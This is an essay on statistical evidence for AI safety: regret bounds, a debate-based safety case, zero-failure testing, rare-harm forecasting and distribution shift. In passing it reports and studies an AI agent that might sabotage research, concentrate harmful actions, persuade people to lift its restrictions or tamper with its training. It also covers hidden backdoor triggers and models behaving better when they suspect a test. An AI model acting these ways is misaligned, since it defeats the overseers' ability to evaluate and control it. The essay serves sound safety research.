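Christiano's target may be too pessimistic about delay. Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy (2026) report in *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* that the best possible worst-case regret for convex losses grows with √(kT) instead of k√T, assuming limits on the range of actions and the steepness of the losses.

One way to derive √(kT) is to have k copies of the learner take turns. Each copy gets the feedback on its last decision before it makes the next one. Each makes T/k decisions and has a regret of about √(T/k), so the total is about √(kT).

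This reduces the bound for routine orders with yearly checks from $500 million to about $2.2 million, which is no longer vacuous, but the bound for the contracts is still $10 trillion.

Ryabchenko and colleagues show that a learner can skip a few very late results without adding much regret. If the results of ten orders arrive 100,000 orders late and all others arrive at once, skipping the ten adds about 10ρ to the regret, while waiting for them could add about 1,000ρ.

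Some effects of a decision take years to appear, and others never do. Christiano therefore accepts the weaker goal that the system do as well as an aligned model in expectation, given what people know at the time. The system may still do worse than the aligned model on some sequences.

### A wrong objective and harm in small steps

The argument assumes that training uses the correct utilities. Christiano chose the low-stakes setting partly to isolate the problem of finding a good objective. If the hospital rewards its software only for low spending, low regret means only that the software learns to spend little, even if the wards run out of bandages. Another commenter pointed out that when inputs change, the model can adapt gradually, but the training signal must be correct on the new cases immediately.

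Harm can also build up in steps too small for anyone to notice. Christiano imagines a world where safeguards make every big change slow. AI systems could still gradually make that world much worse if people didn't understand what each step did. Retraining can't correct this kind of harm if it isn't included in the training objective.

An undated note, *low vs high stakes alignment*, describes a harder case, in which a catastrophe needs 100 conditions, each harmless alone. The note leaves open whether this is low-stakes. It probably isn't under Christiano's formal definition, because an aligned model could still avoid the last condition after the first 99 were met. Almost all of the loss therefore comes from the 100th step, which makes ρ enormous.

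### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies the low-stakes argument to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A *safety case* is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. The main worry here is that the agent might sabotage research, for example by faking results.

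In the scenario, the agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It sends out a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

The company trains the agent through *debate*. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a model that imitates human judges decides who wins. The hope is that people can recognise a flaw once a debater points it out, even if they would not have found it themselves. The safety case makes four main claims:

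1. Training has led both debaters to strategies that neither can improve much.
2. With such strategies, the system is wrong in at most a small share ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim depends on online training. Without it, the error rate could rise because the research questions change, or because the agent behaved well only during training. The company holds a debate about every answer and action, and retrains the agent on the results every k steps. As with any regret bound, this still permits some errors after training.

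The fourth claim is the low-stakes assumption. Buhl and colleagues define Z as the smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome, and the company has to show that the agent can't take that many before the next reset. Suppose Z is 50 and the agent takes 10,000 actions per run, of which 0.1%, or 10, are bad on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more in a run is less than one in 10¹⁸. But an agent that took 50 bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same average. An agent trying to do harm might well concentrate its errors this way, so the company needs to limit the errors in each run as well as the average.

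Buhl and colleagues also give a version of the bound that allows for an imperfect objective:

regret of order ρk√T + ρε′T.

For routine orders with daily checks and an ε′ of 0.1%, the second term is only $10,000 after a million orders, compared with $1 million for the first. But the second term grows in proportion to T and overtakes the first after 10 billion orders. After that, running the system for longer hardly reduces the average loss per decision.

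According to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, current techniques don't make the overall argument strong. For example, nobody knows how to show that the debaters aren't holding back good arguments, and human judges may share the same biases. In the comments on a version posted by the UK government's AI Security Institute, one reader expected the AI systems to persuade people to let them out. One author agreed that the fourth claim was the weakest part, because the agent might talk people out of the restrictions or interfere with its online training, but was more hopeful that other safeguards could prevent this for a useful period.

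### When the stakes are high

In a high-stakes setting, a few bad actions are enough to cause an unacceptable outcome, so the fourth claim is false by definition. The third claim is also false, because online training corrects an error only after the agent has made it.

Buhl and colleagues suggest two possible replacements. The company could hold debates about candidate actions and train on the results before the agent carries any of them out. Generating many candidates for each step could reduce errors further. This approach might justify the third claim, but only part of the fourth. Alternatively, researchers might learn how to find the situations in which a system would misbehave, and use them to build training data that closely resembles deployment. Buhl and colleagues also think it plausible that human judges miss severe errors less often than minor ones, so that the remaining errors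 would do little harm. They are far from confident in any of these ideas.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by three of the same four researchers, makes even the original setting look less safe. It argues that AI-written safety research could contain serious errors that nobody notices, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. If a company relies on that research to release a dangerous system, it may discover the error too late. Resetting the data centre doesn't help, because the harm comes from what people do with the research.

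More studies may not help much either. Suppose ten studies each suggest a new system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is one in 10 billion. If they all depend on the same doubtful assumption, that chance could be 10%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate methods can't combine such related evidence properly. They still consider online learning promising for keeping performance steady when inputs change, so their criticism applies more to the second and fourth claims than to the third.

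### Loss before correction and tolerable loss

Whether a regret bound could be enough for a particular system depends first on how ρk compares with the loss people can tolerate. The product ρk is the most the system can lose before the first correction takes effect. A learner gets no feedback during its first k decisions, so no worst-case regret bound can be far below ρk. The same problem can return after any sudden change.

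The delay k has to include the time it takes to notice an error, retrain the system and replace every copy, and it has to count the decisions that all copies make in that time. If 1,000 hospitals use the same ordering software and each places 100 orders before an update, k is 100,000 and ρk is $1 million.

One way to set the tolerable loss is to compare the system's performance with what would happen without it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a system can fall short of the best possible performance without doing harm. They call performance detrimental only if it is worse than deploying no agent. To judge how bad it is, they also compare it with a future unrelated to human preferences, in which the benefits of past human work are typically lost. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but it moves the world only slightly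 toward such a future.

Suppose aligned ordering software would save the hospital $3 million over a million orders, compared with leaving the job to staff. Software that cost the hospital up to $3 million more than the aligned software over those orders would still leave it no worse off than relying on staff.

| Software's task | Most it can lose before correction | Regret bound, ρ√(kT) | Tolerable loss |
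|---|---|---|---|
| Routine orders, checked daily | $1,000 | $100,000 | $3 million |
| Routine orders, checked yearly | $500,000 | $2.2 million | $3 million |
| Contracts that could bankrupt the hospital | $1 billion | Empty | $3 million |

With daily checks, low regret is probably enough if the objective is right and the software keeps adapting. With yearly checks, the margin is too small to rely on because the bound ignores constants. The contracts fail at the first comparison, but the hospital could reduce ρ by limiting how much the software may spend without approval.

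Small regret is not enough for safety when software sets doses, even if the hospital retrains the software after every patient, because the hospital cannot tolerate a single fatal dose. The hospital needs a limit on the chance of an unsafe dose, either at each decision or over the whole run.

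## What a test with no failures shows

One way to get such a limit is to test the software before using it. Suppose the hospital runs its dosing software on 3,000 past patients whose best doses are known, and every dose is safe. The failure probability may still be above zero even though the failure rate in the test was zero. The number of tests determines how high that probability could be, provided that the software stays the same and that test patients and future patients are independent draws from one distribution.

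### The rule of three

If the software fails with probability p, the chance that it passes all n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Software that fails 1% of the time would pass 3,000 tests less than once in a trillion attempts, so the hospital can rule out a failure rate that high. It can't rule out a failure rate of 0.01%, because software with that rate would pass all 3,000 tests 74% of the time.

By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the 95% upper limit:

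p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 0.0998%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit for n tests is close to 3/n, a shortcut called the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described it in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommend it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who report more than 30 operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations could still have a complication rate of 3%.

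The table shows what different numbers of clean tests would mean for the hospital's 10,000 doses.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure probability | Most failures expected in 10,000 doses | Highest chance of any failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 99 | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 99.995% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 | 63% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01 | 1% |

At 95% confidence, 3,000 tests with no failures are just enough to support a per-instance bound of 0.1%. To limit the chance of any unsafe dose in the run to 1%, the hospital needs about 3 million such tests, or 300 for every dose it plans to set.

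The limit never reaches zero, because 0.05^(1/n) is below 1 for any finite n. Software that fails once in a million doses would pass 3,000 tests 99.7% of the time, so passing them all hardly distinguishes it from perfect software. The hospital can rule out failures only if it can test every case, which requires software that always gives the same answer to the same case and can receive only a limited number of cases.

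The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit, counting the tests that end in failure. It is easy to misread as the probability that the limit is correct given the clean result. Suppose 1,000 companies offer dosing software, and each program has a failure probability of 0.11%. About 37 of the programs will pass all 3,000 tests by luck. The hospital would calculate a limit of 0.0998% for each of those 37, which is below the true failure probability.

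*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also points out that combining several limits gives a result that is too pessimistic. If four equally large wards each have 3,000 clean tests, the limit for each ward is 0.1%, and so is the average of the four. But together they have 12,000 clean tests, which support a limit of 0.025% for a patient from a randomly chosen ward.

### How many tests a certificate takes

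A longer test can support the same limit even with a few failures. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a buyer could certify a vendor's control software without seeing inside it. The buyer runs the software in a simulator and counts an episode as a failure if the software doesn't complete the task or exceeds a safety budget. The software passes if the test shows with 90% confidence that its failure probability is at most 5%.

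| Failures observed | Episodes needed | Observed failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 0% |
| 1 | 77 | 1.3% |
| 10 | 306 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 2,275 | 4.4% |

When a test has some failures, the upper limit is calculated as it is for a clean test. It is the value of p at which there would be only a 10% chance of seeing so few failures. Software that is only slightly better than the requirement needs a very long test to pass. One controller for a simulated car failed in 4.6% of 10,000 episodes and was rejected because the upper limit on its failure rate was 5.1%, which was above the requirement.

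Another controller, for a simulated walking robot, stayed within the safety budget in all 10,000 episodes, but the upper bound on its rate of safety failures was still 0.04%. This is slightly above the 0.03% from the rule of three because GS and colleagues used the union bound to divide the permitted error among nine test settings.

### How sure was the hospital before the test?

The hospital needs a prior to work out how likely the software is to be safe, given its clean record. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) begins with a prior that represents a kind of complete ignorance. Under this prior, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing, so it has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. By the same formula, dosing software with 3,000 clean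 tests has a 23% chance of setting the next 10,000 doses safely.

Other priors give very different answers. The four in the table all have an average failure probability of 0.1% before the test.

| Belief before the test | Chance of 10,000 safe doses after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| The probability is certainly 0.1% | 0.005% |
| It could be anything, but is probably low | 29% |
| It is either 0% or 0.2%, with equal chances | 99.8% |
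| It is 0%, except for a 0.1% chance that every dose is unsafe | 100% |

(The second row uses a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 999.)

*Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) describes the two extremes shown in the first and last rows. In the first row, no number of clean tests changes the estimated probability of failure, while in the last, a single clean test proves that the software is perfect.

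A conclusion that the failure probability is zero therefore depends heavily on the prior. If the prior probability of perfection is zero, as in the second row, it stays zero after any finite number of clean tests. Otherwise, the result depends on the alternatives. In the third row, the test raises the probability of perfection from 50% to 99.8%. If the alternative had been a failure probability of one in a million, the same test would have raised it only to 50.1%.

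Strigini and Wright also prove that using the average failure probability as if it were the true one never overestimates the chance of a run without failures. But it can make the safer of two systems look worse. In their example, one system almost certainly has a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 per use, and another has a 1% chance of always failing and is otherwise almost perfect. The second has an average failure probability 100 times higher, but it has a 99% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without failing, compared with 90.5% for the first.

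Using a prior meant to be neutral still involves a choice, because such priors can disagree with one another, as *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns. After 3,000 clean tests, for example, a uniform prior gives an average failure probability of 0.033%, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives half that. The paper also warns that using the 95% limit in later calculations as a precaution can backfire. A hospital that treated the limit of 0.1% as the software's actual failure rate might keep a more dangerous manual procedure.

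Experts can rarely describe a whole prior, but they may be able to state part of one. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, study what follows from an expert's claim about a system and a stated confidence in that claim. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that the dosing software fails at most once in 100,000 doses. In the worst case, the remaining 1% is the chance that it always fails, so the chance of failure at the next dose is about 1%. 3,000 clean tests rule out software that always fails, and the worst-case chance falls to about 0.0011%. This is far below the 0.1% that the tests alone support, but nearly all of the difference comes from trusting the expert.

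### When the target is one in a billion

Engineers have already met this problem in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If the system just met that target, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

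Systems that make decisions infrequently are easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system that makes one decision a month, but needs only a tenth of a second for each, could be tested to a similar standard in 16 days. Dosing software is closer to this case. At a tenth of a second each, 3 million tests would take three and a half days. But someone also has to check each answer, and if that took a pharmacist one minute per patient, it would add about 25 years of full-time work.

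Repairing each fault and extrapolating the improvement becomes a harder way to reduce testing as more faults are fixed, as Littlewood and Strigini show. In data from one command and control system, after 40 failures the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so the remaining ones cause failures rarely and take longer to find. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends for six programs and found that discovering the last fault before reaching the aircraft target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

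Very strong claims therefore need strong evidence beyond the test itself. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a thousand hours of testing without failure can support an even chance of a million more only if one essentially believed that claim before the test. A developer's record can't usually justify that much confidence. If all ten earlier projects met the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it. Mathematical proofs can help, but they apply to a description of the software and its surroundings, which may be wrong. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

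### How a clean record can mislead

Even if the patients never change, 3,000 results without a failure may provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent tests. Suppose the results cover ten doses for each of 300 patients, and the software gets either all or none of a patient's doses right. The hospital then has only 300 independent tests, and the limit is 1%. To avoid this problem, GS and colleagues start every episode from a new random state with new random disturbances.

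If the software fails one test and the developer fixes it, the hospital needs 3,000 new patients to support the 0.1% limit for the repaired version. The original 3,000 cases may all succeed when they are run again, but the developer has seen the case that failed, and the fix may have introduced a fault that none of these cases reveals. Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix can make software.

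The rule for when to stop testing also affects how often unsafe software passes. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks feasible. Suppose a buyer accepts the software after 45 episodes if none has failed. If one has failed, the buyer continues to 77 episodes and accepts the software if there is no second failure. Software with a failure probability of exactly 5% would then pass 14.5% of the time, not 10%. A third chance, at 105 episodes with two failures, would raise this to 17.6%. A buyer who wants two chances can allow each an error of 5%, which requires 59 episodes with no failures or 93 with one.

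Finally, people have to notice the failures. If staff notice only half of all unsafe doses, 3,000 tests with no observed failures support an upper limit of 0.2% on the rate of unsafe doses. If staff never notice a particular kind of failure, the tests put no limit on its rate. The definition of failure can matter just as much. For the walking robot, under small disturbances designed to cause trouble, the average upper limit on the failure rate was 3% with a safety budget of 100 but 80% with a budget of 25.

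### Learning from near misses

Counting failures ignores how close the successes came to failing. Suppose 30 of the 3,000 test doses were more than 3 mg from the best dose, three were more than 4 mg away, and none was more than 5 mg away. If each extra milligram keeps reducing the number tenfold, we would expect about 0.3 unsafe doses in 3,000, an estimated failure probability of 0.01%. That is a tenth of the limit from the rule of three.

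*Extreme value theory* justifies this kind of extrapolation. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of three families of distributions, whatever the details of the original distribution. In one of them, the *Gumbel* family, the share of cases above a high threshold falls by about the same factor each time the threshold rises by a fixed amount, as in the example. The extrapolation assumes that the sample already reaches the part of the distribution where this pattern holds, and that the pattern continues.

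Extrapolating from near misses can fail if the worst cases have a different cause. Suppose the software misplaces a decimal point for one patient in 5,000. This error produces no near misses, and there is a 55% chance that it won't occur in 3,000 tests, in which case the extrapolation would miss the most dangerous fault.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to language models. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so each question has its own probability of producing a harmful answer. Even if a test produced no harmful answers, these probabilities show which questions were most likely to produce one. Jones and colleagues take the ten highest probabilities, convert them to a scale on which they expect the Gumbel pattern, and fit a straight line to the results.

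For example, suppose the riskiest 1% of questions each have at least a one in nine million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest 0.1% have at least a one in 3,000 chance. The natural logarithm of the probability has halved, from −16 to −8. According to the method, it should halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The riskiest 0.01% should have at least a one in 55 chance, and the riskiest 0.001% at least a one in seven chance. A model could look quite safe in a test with 1,000 questions, even though it would probably face a question this dangerous if it received 100,000.

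The test used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated questions for each. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 questions to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some must have been wrong by far more than a factor of ten. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

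In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, and the forecasts correctly predicted when the highest risk would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that using only ten points makes the forecasts sensitive to the particular test set, which may also be too small to reach the extreme tail. The forecasts also have no guaranteed error rate, so they can't replace an upper limit.

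### Making rare answers common

Measuring a very small probability for even one question can take thousands of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests received a harmful answer. When it gave 10,000 random answers to each, 74% received at least one.

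Their method, *importance sampling*, needs far fewer answers. They alter the model's internal activity to make it less likely to refuse, collect answers from the altered version, and weight each harmful answer by how much less likely the original model was to give it. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered version gives one once in five. In 500 answers from the altered version, about 100 are harmful. The original is 2,000 times less likely to give a harmful answer, so each counts as 0.0005 of one. The total is 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original's rate of one in 10,000. In their tests, the method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many answers.

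The estimate can be too low if the altered version rarely gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives more often. The method also requires access to the model's internals and another model to judge which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues warn that such judges make mistakes and that a capable enough model could hide harmful behaviour from them.

Small changes in wording can also change the risk greatly. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but for one of 25 rewordings it was 28%. A very low estimate for one request is therefore weak evidence of how the model will answer similar ones.

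Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was probably an easy test, since rewordings of the same request could fall in both groups.

The rule of three also limits how well anyone can check such estimates. For one question, Angell and colleagues estimated the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at about five in a trillion. Their ordinary sampling used 10,000 answers per question. Even if all were harmless, they would show only that the chance is below about three in 10,000.

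## Why test results may not carry over to other conditions

A clean test limits the failure probability only for patients from the same distribution as the test patients. Suppose that after its 3,000 clean tests, the hospital also starts using the dosing software at a kidney clinic. One kidney condition affects 0.02% of patients in the test distribution, P, but 20% of patients at the clinic, whose distribution is Q. The software gives everyone with this condition an unsafe dose and everyone else a safe one.

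Its failure probability is therefore 0.02% under P and 20% under Q. A test of 3,000 patients from P has a 55% chance (0.9998^3,000) of including nobody with the condition, so the clean result is not surprising. The hospital's upper limit of 0.1%, from the rule of three, is correct for P, but it does not apply to the clinic, where one dose in five is unsafe.

### How a limit changes between populations

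The hospital can work out what its limit implies for the clinic by comparing how common each type of case is in the two places. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of case x under P and Q, and let f(x) be the chance that the software fails on it. The failure probability is the sum of p(x)f(x) over all cases under P, and the sum of q(x)f(x) under Q. For any case that can occur under P, we can get from the first product to the second by multiplying by the *density ratio*,

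r(x) = q(x) / p(x).

*Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) uses the same identity to estimate a model's prediction error in a new population from data on the old one. If the ratio never exceeds M, these cases contribute at most M times the failure probability under P. The software might also fail on every case that never occurs under P, which gives

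failure probability under Q ≤ M × (failure probability under P) + (share of Q that never occurs under P).

For the clinic, M is 0.2 / 0.0002 = 1,000. An upper limit of 0.1% on the failure probability under P therefore becomes 100% under Q, which is uninformative. To get a limit of 0.1% at the clinic this way, the hospital would have to show that the failure probability under P is at most one in a million, which takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If the hospital tested on the clinic's own patients, 3,000 tests without a failure would be enough.

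The hospital can get a tighter limit if it knows which patients have the high ratio. Patients without the condition are slightly less common at the clinic, with a ratio of about 0.8. If we assume that the software fails on every patient with the condition and apply the ratio only to the rest, the limit is 20% + 0.8 × 0.1%, or 20.08%, which is barely above the true value.

All of this assumes that f(x) is the same in both places and only the mix of cases changes. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*, and *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) describes it as a common kind of distribution shift. A change in f(x) itself can be worse. If a supplier starts delivering a stronger drug, the patients stay the same and every ratio is 1, yet every dose could become unsafe.

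### Ratios without a maximum

Often there is no largest ratio. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, note that most theory on estimating these ratios assumes limits on them that may not hold in practice. For example, suppose a blood value follows a bell curve at both the hospital and the clinic, with the same spread but an average one standard deviation higher at the clinic. For a patient x standard deviations above the hospital's average, the ratio is e^(x − 1/2). This is about 12 when x is 3 and 90 when x is 5, and it grows without limit as x increases.

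The failure probability at the clinic can still have a useful limit. For a given failure probability under P, the worst possible software fails exactly where the ratio is highest, here on the patients with the highest blood values. The top 0.1% of the hospital's patients are more than 3.09 standard deviations above average, and 1.8% of the clinic's patients are above that level. A limit of 0.1% under P therefore becomes a limit of 1.8% under Q. Xu and colleagues likewise find that controlling errors depends on how the ratio behaves in its tail, among the rare cases where it is very large.

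### Adding instead of multiplying

A different bound adds a number to the failure probability instead of multiplying it. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. "The software fails" is one such event, so under covariate shift

failure probability under Q ≤ failure probability under P + total variation distance.

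The table applies both bounds to three changes, starting from a limit of 0.1% under P.

| Change | Largest ratio | Total variation distance | Limit from the ratio | Limit from the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kidney condition goes from 0.02% to 20% of patients | 1,000 | 19.98% | 100% | 20.1% |
| Patients over 65 go from 30% to 60% | 2 | 30% | 0.2% | 30.1% |
| Children, absent from the test, become 5% of patients | 0.95 for adults | 5% | 5.1% | 5.1% |

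The distance gives a better limit than the ratio when a small group becomes much more common, but a worse one when large groups grow moderately. The distance rarely helps with a strict per-instance bound. To reach a limit of 0.2%, a hospital would need a distance of at most 0.1%, so its new patients as a group would have to be almost indistinguishable from the old ones.

### A distance the hospital can measure

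Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a version of the total variation bound with an extra term for cases where the correct answer differs between the two places. They consider the bound of limited use because total variation distance can't be estimated accurately from samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, if patient records are detailed enough, no two are identical, so two samples from the same hospital share no more records than samples from different hospitals.

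Their main theorem instead compares the populations only in ways that matter for a chosen class of rules. Suppose each rule gives a yes or no answer to the question of whether the standard dose is safe for a patient. For any rule h in the class,

error under Q ≤ error under P + D + λ.

Here, D is the largest difference between P and Q in how often any two rules in the class disagree. The rule h* has the lowest sum of error under P and error under Q of any rule in the class, and λ (lambda) is that sum.

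The bound follows from combining three facts. Under Q, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two rules disagree. Their rate of disagreement is at most D higher under Q than under P. Under P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong.

In the clinic example, suppose h calls the standard dose safe for everyone, and another rule in the class checks for the kidney condition and is always right. The two rules disagree on 0.02% of patients under P and 20% under Q. If no other pair's disagreement rate changes more between P and Q, D is 19.98%. λ is zero because the second rule makes no errors. The bound is then 0.02% + 19.98% = 20%, which equals h's actual error rate under Q.

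Now suppose the records don't mention the condition and look the same in both places. No rule can distinguish the hospital's patients from the clinic's, so D is zero. But the best rule is wrong about 0.02% of patients at the hospital and 20% at the clinic, so λ is 20.02%.

The hospital can estimate D from patient records alone, but it can't estimate λ without knowing the right answers for some of the clinic's patients. In the second case, the hospital would therefore get no warning from the records. Estimating D also takes a lot of data. For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 records from each place, the theorem's allowance for sampling error is 57 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing the allowance to 0.1 points would take about 7.6 billion records from each place. The theorem helps explain why a rule fails in a new place, but no hospital could use it to certify a limit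 of 0.1%.

### What a true zero implies

A failure probability of exactly zero carries over much better than a small one. If the software never fails on any case that can occur under P, it doesn't matter how much more common some of those cases become under Q, because 1,000 times zero is still zero. The density-ratio bound then reduces to its last term, the share of Q that never occurs under P.

That term can be as large as 100%. Suppose the software makes no errors on any possible adult patient, and the test distribution contains only adults. In a ward where 5% of patients are children, it could fail on 5% of patients, and in a children's hospital it could fail on every patient.

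### Two models with the same test results

*Black-box* tests look only at what a system outputs, not at how it works inside. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) studies how accurately any such test can estimate the risk of using a system. The argument compares a safe model with one that behaves identically except on *trigger* cases, which are rare in testing but common in use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow but whose owner encounters snow on nearly every trip.

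Let a be the share of trigger cases in testing and b the share in use. L is the difference in average loss between trigger cases and all others, and n is the number of tests. A *passive* tester takes random cases from the test distribution. The chance that none of them is a trigger is (1 − a)ⁿ, and in that event the two models give the tester the same evidence. The tester then has to make the same estimate for both, although their true risks differ by bL. Srivastava proves that for at least one of the two models, the expected error of the estimate is at least

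(bL/4) × (1 − a)ⁿ.

For the clinic, a is 0.02%, b is 20%, n is 3,000, and L is 1 if each unsafe dose counts as a loss of 1. The expected error is at least 2.7 percentage points, or 27 times the limit the hospital wants to certify.

This bound could be twice as large. In the 55% of tests that include no trigger, the errors for the two models add up to at least 20 points, so they average at least 10, and 55% of 10 is 5.5 points. Srivastava's proof gives only half of this because it first turns the estimate into a choice between the two models. With 15,000 patients, the test would have a 95% chance of including a trigger, and Srivastava's bound would fall to 0.25 points.

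An *adaptive* tester chooses each case after seeing the earlier results. To make this tester's job hard, Srivastava scatters the triggers at random over all possible cases, so that every new case has the same chance a of being a trigger, however the tester picks it. The expected error is then at least

(aL/4) × (1 − na).

This bound contains *a* where the passive bound contains *b*, because triggers scattered at random are on average no more common in use than in testing. With the clinic's numbers, it is only 0.002 percentage points. But the assumption of random scatter fits the clinic badly, since patients with a kidney condition are not scattered at random. A pharmacist who suspects that the software handles kidney disease poorly can test it on one such patient and find the fault immediately, so knowing what might go wrong is far more useful here than running thousands of random tests.

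Someone could also hide a trigger deliberately. In another of Srivastava's constructions, the model is unsafe only when its input contains the solution to a mathematical puzzle that nobody can solve without a secret key. Whoever has the key can turn every input the model receives in use into a trigger, but a tester with realistic computing power has almost no chance of finding one. This result relies on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography.

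Srivastava's bounds describe the worst case. They assume that the unsafe model shows no sign of being unsafe outside the trigger cases, and that the tester has no access to the deployment distribution. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds don't show that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

One possible trigger is the absence of a test. Recent AI models often suspect that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own analysis found that this suspicion shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2. If a model behaves more safely when it suspects a test, a clean test record is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better in one evaluation because of their training or because they recognised the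 test, according to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026).

### Reweighting the old test

If the hospital knows the density ratios, it can reuse its old test results for the clinic by counting each failure r(x) times, a method called *importance weighting*. The resulting estimate equals the failure probability for Q on average over all possible tests, but the estimate from a single test can be far off. In the clinic example, each failure on a patient with the condition counts 1,000 times, which adds 1,000/3,000, or 33 percentage points, to the estimate.

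| Patients with the condition among 3,000 | Chance | Estimated failure probability at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 0% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 67% |
| 3 or more | 2% | 100% or more |

The estimate can never equal the true value of 20%, and it is only about as precise as testing two or three patients at the clinic. *Stratified Learning* (2021) notes that large weights can make reweighted predictions unreliable, and that the variance may rise sharply as the number of features grows.

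Reweighting also doesn't help when a test has no failures, because if every loss is zero, the weighted average is zero whatever the weights are. The hospital would learn more from a few new patients from the clinic. With only 14, the chance that at least one has the condition is 96%.

### What it costs to repair a guarantee

In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how well such repairs work for systems that answer only when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. They aimed for at least 90% of answers to be correct. Their experiments on distribution shift used five models that sort short user requests by what the user wants. Some requests are *out of scope*, meaning they fit none of the available categories.

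They first raised the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. In a separate experiment, they kept the same requests but turned some of the models' confident, correct answers into errors to simulate a change in the right answers.

| Change | Repair | Correct among answered | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% out of scope | None | 75.3% | – |
| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with the true ratios | 93.5% | 45.5% |
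| 30% out of scope | Reweighting with estimated ratios | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| 5% of right answers changed | New labelled data | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| 10% of right answers changed | New labelled data | – | None |

Reweighting with the true ratios met the target, but the systems then answered fewer than half of all requests. With estimated ratios, which are all that most users would have, they answered more requests but missed the target. Reweighting worked this well partly because the old data already contained a reasonable number of out-of-scope requests. A group as rare as the patients with the kidney condition would be much harder to reweight.

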